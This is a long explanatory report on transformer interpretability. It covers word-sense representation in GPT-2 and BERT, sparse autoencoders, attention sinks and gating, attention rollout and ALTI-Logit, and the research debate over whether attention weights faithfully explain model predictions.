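| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Same response to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The second row fits the idea that GPT-2 represents sense B separately, because the damage is almost entirely to that sense. The first row is less convincing, since disabling random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount, though in the other direction. If one sense's neurons were suppressing the other sense, disabling them might improve predictions for the other sense, but its perplexity changed by only −0.10 in one case and +0.10 in the other. Effects this small are not evidence of suppression, but they don't rule it out.

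### Splitting a vector into features

Neurons may be the wrong units to examine, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one concept can involve many neurons. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the model's vector and x₀ is a constant. Each d is a feature, scaled to length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature in this particular vector. Strengths are never negative, and most should be zero. The dictionary size M is much larger than the number of entries in x. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

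‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder what words mean, so a feature for the planet sense of "Mars" would be a discovery about the model. Nothing in the formula guarantees one, however, because it rewards accuracy and sparsity but not meaning.

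Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether such features distinguish senses. They took 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. Half the pairs were labelled as having the same meaning and half as having different meanings. One pair contrasts astronauts walking in outer "space" with the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the strongest feature at the word was the same in both sentences.

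Minegishi and colleagues added "The space means" after the example sentence and took the vector at this second "space" rather than at the first. Their main model, GPT-2 small, reads left to right, so at the first "space" it could not yet have used "between his teeth". The second "space" comes after the whole sentence, which makes the comparison fairer. But the result applies to a later mention of the word, just before the model would give a definition, and the first mention might look different.

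For the astronaut sentence, the strongest feature favoured "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" as output words. For the teeth sentence, it favoured "layout", "occupied" and "vacated". These two features look like senses, but the features for "ball" are less clear. In a sentence about a dance, the strongest one favoured "oons", which would complete "balloons". Some sense vectors in a Backpack similarly predict the next word piece. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature is sometimes unrelated to the word's meaning.

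Accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the features and the meanings either both matched or both differed. Chance is 50%. The columns give the dictionary's size as a multiple of the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's vector.

| | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 4** | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| **Layer 6** | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

A publicly available autoencoder for GPT-2 small had a similar accuracy of 66%. Minegishi and colleagues report that the strongest feature was the same in 94% of pairs with the same meaning. It differed in only 38% of pairs with different meanings, so it usually did not distinguish them. A public autoencoder for the larger model Gemma 2 2B did worse, with an overall accuracy of 52% and a different strongest feature in only 30% of pairs with different meanings.

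The 38% figure is the test's specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that had different features. Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity rose from about layer 6 of the 12 onwards, and concluded that deeper layers distinguish senses better. They also trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of layer 4. Specificity was markedly higher for the attention output than for the other two, so they concluded that attention helps distinguish a word's meanings.

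But specificity is easy to inflate. As they point out, an autoencoder whose features fired at random would almost never repeat a feature, so its specificity would be nearly 100% while its accuracy stayed at 50%. The attention output also had a lower F1 score than the other two. Since there were equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, a lower F1 with higher specificity means that the features also matched less often when the meaning was the same. Attention outputs therefore differed more between sentences in general, and it is unclear how much of the difference was about meaning. The finding also concerns what attention writes into the residual stream, not the attention weights, and a head could write different things for two senses with exactly the same weights.

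Ait Hou and Hwa looked at all the features active at an ambiguous word, not only the strongest. In GPT-2, between 18% and about 32% of them, depending on the layer, fired about equally for both senses. A dictionary four times larger did not reduce this share. The two dictionaries were roughly 40 and 170 times the vector's width, so this result is consistent with Minegishi and colleagues, whose accuracy levelled off at around 64 times. One feature fired about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick".

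*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* found the greatest separation in the middle layers. Together, the experiments suggest that transformers represent many sense differences and that some parts of the model respond much more to one sense than another. They do not show that the model holds a complete set of senses with one feature for each.

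### A list of senses or one adjustable meaning

Philosophers and linguists also disagree about how people represent word meanings. On the sense enumeration view, the mind stores a list of senses for each word, and context selects one. On the core representation view, the mind stores a single meaning for each word, and context modifies it. On the meaning continuity view, a word's possible meanings fill a region of a continuous space, and each use of the word is a point in that region.

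Grindrod argues that a transformer combines the second and third views. The argument has four premises:

1. A transformer interprets the sentences it receives, and its contextual vectors are that interpretation.
2. Each word has one starting vector, which already carries meaning.
3. Attention modifies this vector in every context, and the architecture gives it no list of senses to choose from.
4. Contextual vectors can vary continuously, so a word has no fixed number of possible readings.

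Grindrod concludes from the second and third premises that the starting vector is a core meaning that context adjusts. It follows from the fourth premise that the adjusted meanings lie in a continuous space.

Grindrod assumes the first premise and accepts that it is controversial. A reader who rejects it can still treat the transformer as a model of how interpretation might work. The clusters in RoBERTa support the second premise against "meaning eliminativism", the view that words have no stored meaning and that people work out each use from context and general knowledge. The third premise follows from the attention formula. For the fourth, Grindrod cites Nair and others (2020), who found that distances between senses in BERT correlate with people's judgments of how related the senses are. The planet and chocolate bar senses of "Mars" should then lie further apart than the building and institution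 senses of "school".

The main target is sense enumeration. Its critics object that it gives "school" several separate entries, just as it does "bank", although people process the two kinds of word differently. They also object that no list of senses could be complete, because speakers keep using words in new ways. Grindrod's account avoids the second problem, but it also treats the two kinds of word alike, by giving each word a single core meaning. This is plausible for "school", whose senses overlap, but much less so for "rock" or "Mars". The core meaning of "Mars" would have to be something that a planet and a chocolate bar have in common. Grindrod calls this result counterintuitive, and replies that the starting vector may somehow encode that the word has several separate meanings.

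That reply creates a difficulty for the argument. If one vector can encode two separate meanings, the core may be a list in another format, and later layers may select from it. The third premise is only that the designers did not build in a list, and training could still have produced something that works like one. Continuous numbers do not rule this out, since the neural network of Rodd and colleagues passed through intermediate patterns and still settled on one of two learned meanings. The views are also not so far apart, since Grindrod mentions versions of meaning continuity in which a word's uses cluster into distinct senses. The architecture alone therefore does not resolve the dispute, and a model could work one way for "Mars" and another for "school".

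### What "outweighs" would mean

Whether the model holds separate senses determines what it could mean for the planet sense of "Mars" to outweigh the candy sense. The core representation view has two rows because its supporters disagree about whether the core contains too much information or too little. Grindrod leaves open which is true of transformers.

| How the model represents "Mars" | What "rover" does | What "outweighs" could mean |
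|---|---|---|
| A list of two senses | Helps select one | The planet entry is more active than the candy entry |
| A core containing both senses | Weakens the candy part or strengthens the planet part | More of the planet part remains |
| A core containing neither sense | Adds information about the planet | Nothing, since the candy sense was never there |
| A point in a continuous space | Moves the point | The point is closer to planet uses than to candy uses |

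The vector contains two things that could compete only in the first two rows. In the last row, "outweighs" means only that the vector is closer to one sense than to the other, as a town can be closer to Paris than to Rome. The BERT experiments measured this kind of closeness, so they support saying that the vector for a word like "Mars" is closer to one sense, but not that two senses compete inside it.

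Even comparing the senses can be misleading when they are related. Grindrod gives the example of a sentence about a school that "was built on an ancient church" and that Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, had reprimanded. The sentence uses "school" once to mean both the building and the institution, yet it sounds natural. A model that let one sense outweigh the other would lose part of the sentence's meaning.

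## Attention weight and actual contribution

Suppose the vector at "Mars" ends up closer to the planet uses of the word than to the candy uses. How far the vector moves, and in which direction, depends on both the attention weights and the information a head copies from each position. A dark square at "rover" in a heatmap shows only that the weight there is high, so it doesn't establish that "rover" moved the vector toward the planet uses.

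### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key circuit, made up of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head looks. The output-value circuit, made up of W_V and W_O, determines what it copies from there. Written out for one head, the two parts are:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢW_Q W_Kᵀxⱼᵀ / √dₖ

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼW_V W_O

The score depends on both the receiving position i and the source position j, but the vector the head copies, xⱼW_V W_O, depends only on j. If the positions of "reached" and "Mars" both give "rover" a weight of 0.5 in the same head, they receive the same vector from "rover".

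Elhage and colleagues found that this division causes errors in small models. If a single head makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The head can attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but it copies the same information in both cases.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed. In a transformer without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, so the tokens' contributions add up. Models in general use have MLPs, which break this sum, but it still holds for the output of a single head.

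For "The rover reached Mars", we assume the residual stream has a direction d that runs from the candy uses of "Mars" to the planet uses. Position j's contribution along d is its attention weight times the dot product of xⱼW_V W_O with d. The weights below come from the earlier example, and the values in the third column are invented.

| Token | Attention weight | Push towards the planet per unit of weight | Contribution |
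|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| rover | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| reached | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Mars | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

"Reached" contributes nearly three times as much as "rover" despite having less than half the attention weight. This could happen if the head mostly copies grammatical information from "rover", such as the fact that it is the subject, while an earlier layer has already added information about a spacecraft to the position of "reached".

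### Weighting attention by vector length

Finding the direction d requires examples of both senses. A simpler correction, which needs no examples, comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

The double bars stand for length, and b_V is a constant that some models, including BERT, add to the value vector. By this measure, a token with a large weight but a very short vector contributes little.

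Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT adds a separator token after each paragraph, and earlier studies had found that this token receives very large weights. Its vectors were short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06).

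The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation. Within a typical head, vector lengths ranged from about 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, which would rarely reverse the order of two words if one had more than twice the weight of the other. Rarer words did have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the weights showed almost no such pattern. So a heatmap is likely to overstate the contribution of a word like "the" relative to "rover".

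Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction against human judgments. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. At the best layer, matching by the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and matching by the largest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Two older programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Averaged across all layers, the transformer's error rates were 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with weighted vectors, so choosing the right layer reduces error more than the correction does.

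Length also has a weakness for ambiguous words that does not show up in translation. Suppose the vector copied from "rover" has length 3 but is nearly at right angles to the planet direction, while the vector from "reached" has length 1.5 and points exactly along it. Multiplying these lengths by the attention weights gives 1.59 for "rover" and 0.30 for "reached", but "reached" contributes more to the planet sense. Length measures how much a word changes the vector overall, and most of that change may be unrelated to which Mars is meant.

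### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives large weights although it carries little information. Xiao and others introduced the name in 2023. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by both properties, so a large weight alone does not make a token a sink. In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

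*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads in which the first token received an average weight above 0.3, using ordinary text, random tokens, and a single repeated token.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
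| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The sinks remain even when the input is random tokens, which have no meaning as a text. They disappear from three of the models when one token is repeated, because every position then has the same vector and the weight spreads out across the positions. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a stricter threshold of 0.8 on the Llama 3.1 models. In the model with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads exceeded it, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

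These measurements make the invented heatmap for "The rover reached Mars" look unrealistic, because it gives the first token, "The", a weight of only 0.07. If the score for "The" were 4 instead of 0 and the other scores were unchanged, its weight would rise to 0.81, while "rover" would fall from 0.53 to 0.11 and "reached" from 0.20 to 0.04. Anyone reading the row as an explanation would then have to conclude that "The" determined which Mars the sentence is about.

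If the value vector of the sink is close to zero, the large weight mainly makes the rest of the head's output weaker. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a formula, which in the notation used here is

headᵢ ≈ (1 − αᵢ,sink) Σⱼ α̃ᵢⱼvⱼ

where the sum leaves out the sink and the weights α̃ᵢⱼ are rescaled to sum to 1 without it. The factor in front works like a volume control. In the example it is 0.19, and the total push towards the planet drops from about 0.40 to 0.08. "Reached" still contributes nearly three times as much as "rover".

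Many sinks do have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the first token's value vector was usually 5% to 30% as long as a typical one from the same head. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. For models that process images as well as text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks encode information about the whole input. Deleting the sink's column from a heatmap could therefore hide a real contribution.

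### Why models develop sinks

One explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when none of the available tokens is useful, and a sink can take the weight with little effect on the output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's was the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

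Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models with altered attention. In one version, each head had an extra key that any position could attend to, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, and the model predicted text as well as before, which shows that a sink does not need to carry information. In another version, they replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the new function but made the weights sum to 1 again, the share rose to 30%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the constraint reduced the share from 45% to 2%, but the model predicted text slightly less well.

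Barbero and colleagues argue that having many inactive heads helps a model because attention blends the vectors at different positions, and blending them in layer after layer can make them too similar to be useful. Sinks slow this blending. When the researchers changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the vectors at other positions much more if they had removed the beginning marker. They also trained models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on longer texts, where there is more to blend, developed more sinks, and those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none.

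*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies, producing enormous values in a few entries. Normalisation then shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing, and the vectors of different first tokens become nearly identical. A head can learn to send its weight to this constant vector by default. In the seven models checked, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these enormous values when placed first. The column for "The" would therefore probably be almost as dark if the sentence began with "A" or "Every".

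Sun and colleagues also trained models from scratch and found that the enormous values are not essential to sinks. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46% to 45%. Head size mattered more. With 8 entries per key instead of 128, only 4% of heads had a sink, probably because the keys had too few dimensions for the head to separate the sink's key from the others.

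### Gated attention

If sinks serve to turn a head down, a direct control should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a control, called a gate, to each head:

gated headᵢ = headᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW_θ)

W_θ is another learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate depends on the receiving position, so a head can contribute strongly at "Mars" and very little at "reached". In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

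Sun and colleagues confirmed that gates of this kind remove sinks with little effect on prediction, as long as the gate responds to the current vector. This weakens the argument of Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning to use long texts. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a test of long-text abilities and the ordinary version scored 31.7. A model may need some way to limit blending, but a sink is not the only way. Existing models can still depend heavily on the sink they were trained with. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning marker from a small model that had always seen it during training, its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

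A gated model's heatmaps are easier to read because the first column no longer takes most of the weight, but they don't show the gate. A head at "Mars" could give "rover" a weight of 0.53 and then multiply its whole output by 0.01. The average gate value in the 15-billion-parameter model was only 0.12, so strong suppression was common. Because the gate acts on each entry of the output separately, it could also block the entries that "rover" mainly affects and let through those that "reached" affects, which would change the order of their contributions.

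### Different weights with the same output

Another problem with the weights is that, in long texts, many different sets of them can give a head exactly the same output, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). A simple example is a head with only one number in each value vector: 0 for "The", 2 for "rover" and 1 for "reached".

| | The | rover | reached | Output |
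|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 |
| Second set of weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |

"Reached" has the darkest square in one heatmap and the lightest in the other, but the later layers receive the same number in both cases.

Real value vectors have more entries, and each entry of the output constrains the weights. With n tokens and d_v entries per value vector, there are n unknown weights and at most d_v + 1 constraints, including the requirement that the weights sum to 1. If n is greater than d_v + 1, infinitely many sets of weights that sum to 1 give the same output. The weights also can't be negative, but a softmax makes every weight positive, so they can always change at least slightly without falling below zero.

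In BERT, d_v is 64, so the result applies to any text of 66 tokens or more. Many newer models use 128, which raises the minimum to 130 tokens, still a short text for a chatbot. The result does not apply to the four-token sentence "The rover reached Mars" unless the tokens' value vectors happen to line up in a special way.

The proof also does not show how different the alternatives are. A weight of 0.001 can fall by no more than 0.001, so if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its weights may have little room to change. To measure this in practice, Brunner and colleagues removed the part of BERT's weights that has no influence on the output and called the rest "effective attention". It was identical to the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the two grew increasingly different as texts lengthened to 128 tokens. Effective attention also lacked the peak at the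 separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using vector lengths.

Effective attention is harder to display than ordinary attention because its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. The proof that other weights can give the same output is also limited, because a model computes its weights from its queries and keys and may be unable to produce the alternatives. An alternative that gives the same output for one text will usually give a different output for another. Whether the existence of alternatives disqualifies weights as explanations is part of a larger dispute.

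### Words mix across layers

So far, this report has treated the column for "rover" as representing the word itself, which is accurate only in the first layer. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much words mix in BERT's later layers by measuring how sensitive each contextual vector was to each input word. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position decreased steadily from layer to layer, but usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the rest came from nearby words. The column for "rover" is therefore likely to reflect "rover" more than any other word, but it may also reflect the other three words, since all of them are nearby in a four-word sentence.

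Information can also reach "Mars" indirectly. A head in the first layer might copy something from "rover" to "reached", and a head in the second layer might then copy it from "reached" to "Mars". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its weights are the product of the two heads' attention tables, and what it copies depends on the product of their value and output matrices. The second layer's heatmap would show a dark square at "reached", although the information came from "rover". Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads played only a small part in their two-layer models, but larger models have many more pairs of heads that could combine this way.

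### Attention rollout by hand

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the original words. It treats each vector as a mixture of the vectors one layer below and multiplies the mixing proportions through the layers. In the notation of Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, the proportions for layer l form a table Cˡ whose rows sum to 1, and the result after L layers is

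M = Cᴸ · … · C² · C¹

A common way to fill in each table is to average the attention weights over all heads and count them as half of the mixture. The other half goes to the position itself, because the residual stream carries its existing vector forward. Suppose this gives the following invented proportions after the first layer of a left-to-right model.

| Position | The | rover | reached | Mars |
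|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rover | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| reached | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Mars | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the second layer, let the average attention weights at "Mars" be 0.1 for "The", 0.1 for "rover", 0.6 for "reached" and 0.2 for "Mars". Halving them and adding 0.5 for the position itself gives proportions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. To find the total share of the word "rover", multiply each of these by the amount of "rover" that the position already contains:

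0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.285

The first term is the route through "The", which contains nothing from "rover". The next is the route through the position of "rover" itself, and it is the smallest of the other three. Repeating the calculation for each word gives the full row:

| | The | rover | reached | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in the second layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
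| Share after rollout | 0.13 | 0.285 | 0.225 | 0.36 |

In the second layer's heatmap, "reached" has six times the weight of "rover". After rollout, "rover" has the larger share, because much of what "Mars" receives from "reached" originally came from "rover".

Rollout corrects only for mixing. It multiplies the attention tables of a virtual head but ignores the value and output matrices, which determine what information gets through. A sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector close to zero therefore counts as a major source, and its share can grow with every layer. Averaging over heads hides the difference between a head that responds to meaning and one that always attends to the previous token. Rollout also splits the weight evenly between attention and the residual stream, which is only a convention, and it leaves out the MLPs. Its shares are never negative, so it cannot show that a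 word pushed "Mars" away from a sense.

### Tracing a prediction back to words

Ferrando and colleagues combined this kind of tracing with the vectors that the heads copy. Their method, ALTI-Logit, starts from the model's score for a possible next word, known as a logit. The residual stream is a sum, so the logit is too, and the method can calculate how much each position adds to it through attention in each layer. This calculation accounts for the attention weights, the value and output matrices, and normalisation.

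Those amounts still belong to positions. To assign them to words, ALTI-Logit uses a table of mixing proportions, as rollout does, but computes the proportions from the copied vectors and the residual stream instead of from the weights alone. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts "time" and two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at one position and a quarter of the vector at the other, so its contribution is

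10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

Without the correction for mixing, "upon" would get credit for the full 10 from its own position and nothing from the other.

The method can also compare two possible next words by subtracting each earlier word's contribution to one from its contribution to the other. After "The rover reached Mars and entered its", one could calculate how much each earlier word favours "orbit" over "wrapper". Because the result can be negative, showing that a word favours "wrapper", the method is better suited to comparing competing senses than rollout is.

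Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit mainly on grammar, using GPT-2 and other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one type of sentence, for example, the model has to predict "has" or "have" depending on the subject. They checked how highly each method ranked the word that determines the correct choice. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the correction for mixing ranked it higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The correction helped most when the subject was far from the verb.

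This is encouraging, but the test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would. If a model predicted "has" for some other reason, a method that correctly identified that reason would score badly. ALTI-Logit also does not attribute to any input word what the MLPs themselves add to the logit. If planet information from "rover" reaches a position and an MLP there doubles its effect on the prediction, ALTI-Logit does not credit the increase to "rover".

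A newer approach, from Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke's *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (2025), multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. An attention sink with no effect on the output would have a gradient near zero and largely drop out. The method then averages the results over all heads and layers and divides the credit among the input tokens using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a group's payoff among its members.

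Averaging over layers treats a position in the last layer as if it still held only its original word, which again ignores the mixing of information between positions. Eggen and colleagues also set negative gradients to zero to focus on evidence that supports the output. If a classifier chose the chocolate bar as the meaning of "Mars" in "The astronaut unwrapped a Mars", the explanation could therefore show the support from "unwrapped" but not the opposing evidence from "astronaut".

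## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

If a classifier labels "The rover reached Mars" as astronomy rather than food and gives "rover" a high attention weight, many people would say that the weight explains the label. In 2019, several groups of researchers tested claims like this and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they expected different things from an explanation.

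### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two. The dark square at "rover" is plausible because a person would choose the same word, but the classifier might have relied on "Mars" alone. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would have to know already how the model reached its output, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

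An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works.

A claim about faithfulness also has to specify whether a word was necessary or sufficient. "Rover" was necessary if the classifier would have chosen a different label without it, and sufficient if the classifier would have chosen astronomy from "rover" alone. In "The orbiting rover reached Mars", "orbiting" and "rover" might each be sufficient, which would make neither necessary. In a review that calls a film "not good", both words may be necessary for a negative label and neither sufficient. Two common scores measure these properties:

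comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top-ranked words alone)

Here f is the model's output for the label it originally chose. If an explanation ranks the words well, removing the top-ranked words should change the output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. A good explanation therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

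### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights usually fail as faithful explanations:

1. If the weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance.
2. Very different weights should also lead to a different prediction.
3. In the main models they tested, neither was consistently true.

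These models were not transformers. Each had an encoder that produced a vector hₜ for every word, and a single attention layer that averaged those vectors using weights αₜ. The prediction depended only on that average:

prediction = g(Σₜ αₜhₜ)

The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, carrying information along, so the vector at any word can reflect the whole text. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Their ten datasets included film reviews, news articles, hospital records and questions about short stories.

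They compared the weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures the change in the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. The ranges below cover the different labels in a dataset.

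| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across all the datasets, the BiLSTM's average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. The simple encoder's average τ with gradients was higher, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84.

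*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that τ can be misleading because the order of the many words with tiny weights is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and replied that the same noise should have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet on average those two measures agreed with each other more than either did with the BiLSTM's weights. They conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words, and they didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so a low correlation alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

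To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Every dataset had many such texts, including some where one word had originally received a large weight. The clearest exception was hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic, probably because a few words in them almost determine the label.

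The encoder's mixing of information between words may explain much of this. Suppose a BiLSTM has spread the evidence for astronomy across "The rover reached Mars", so that the vectors at the four words score 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.1 for that label. Any set of attention weights then gives a weighted average between 2.0 and 2.2. With the simple encoder, the four scores might be 0, 2.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and moving weight from "rover" to "The" would lower the average substantially.

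Two later results fit this account. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention weights matched the importance of the encoder's vectors better than that of the original words. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* tested an LSTM trained to produce distinct vectors at different positions. The correlation between its attention weights and gradients was about 65% higher on average than in an ordinary LSTM.

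### Removing what the model attends to most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the output, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews, choosing among five or ten labels. The main model attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For each text, they set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed. They then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

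In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing either the most attended sentence or a random one left the label unchanged. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the most attended sentence changed it. The most attended sentence mattered more often than a random one but was usually not necessary. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences in a text may reveal its topic, as in a question about sport.

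Because this redundancy makes it unfair to test one sentence at a time, they also removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient for each attention weight, not for each word. In all 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering items by attention weight multiplied by its gradient often did slightly better still. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing between words is a large part of the problem.

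Checking only whether the label changes would miss a removal that lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 55%, so Serrano and Smith also measured changes in the label probabilities. Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random one. But even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

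A test on translation produced a result more favourable to attention as an explanation. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed the attention weights of a recurrent German-to-English translator for one output word at a time and counted how often it still produced the same word.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
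|---|---|---|
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |

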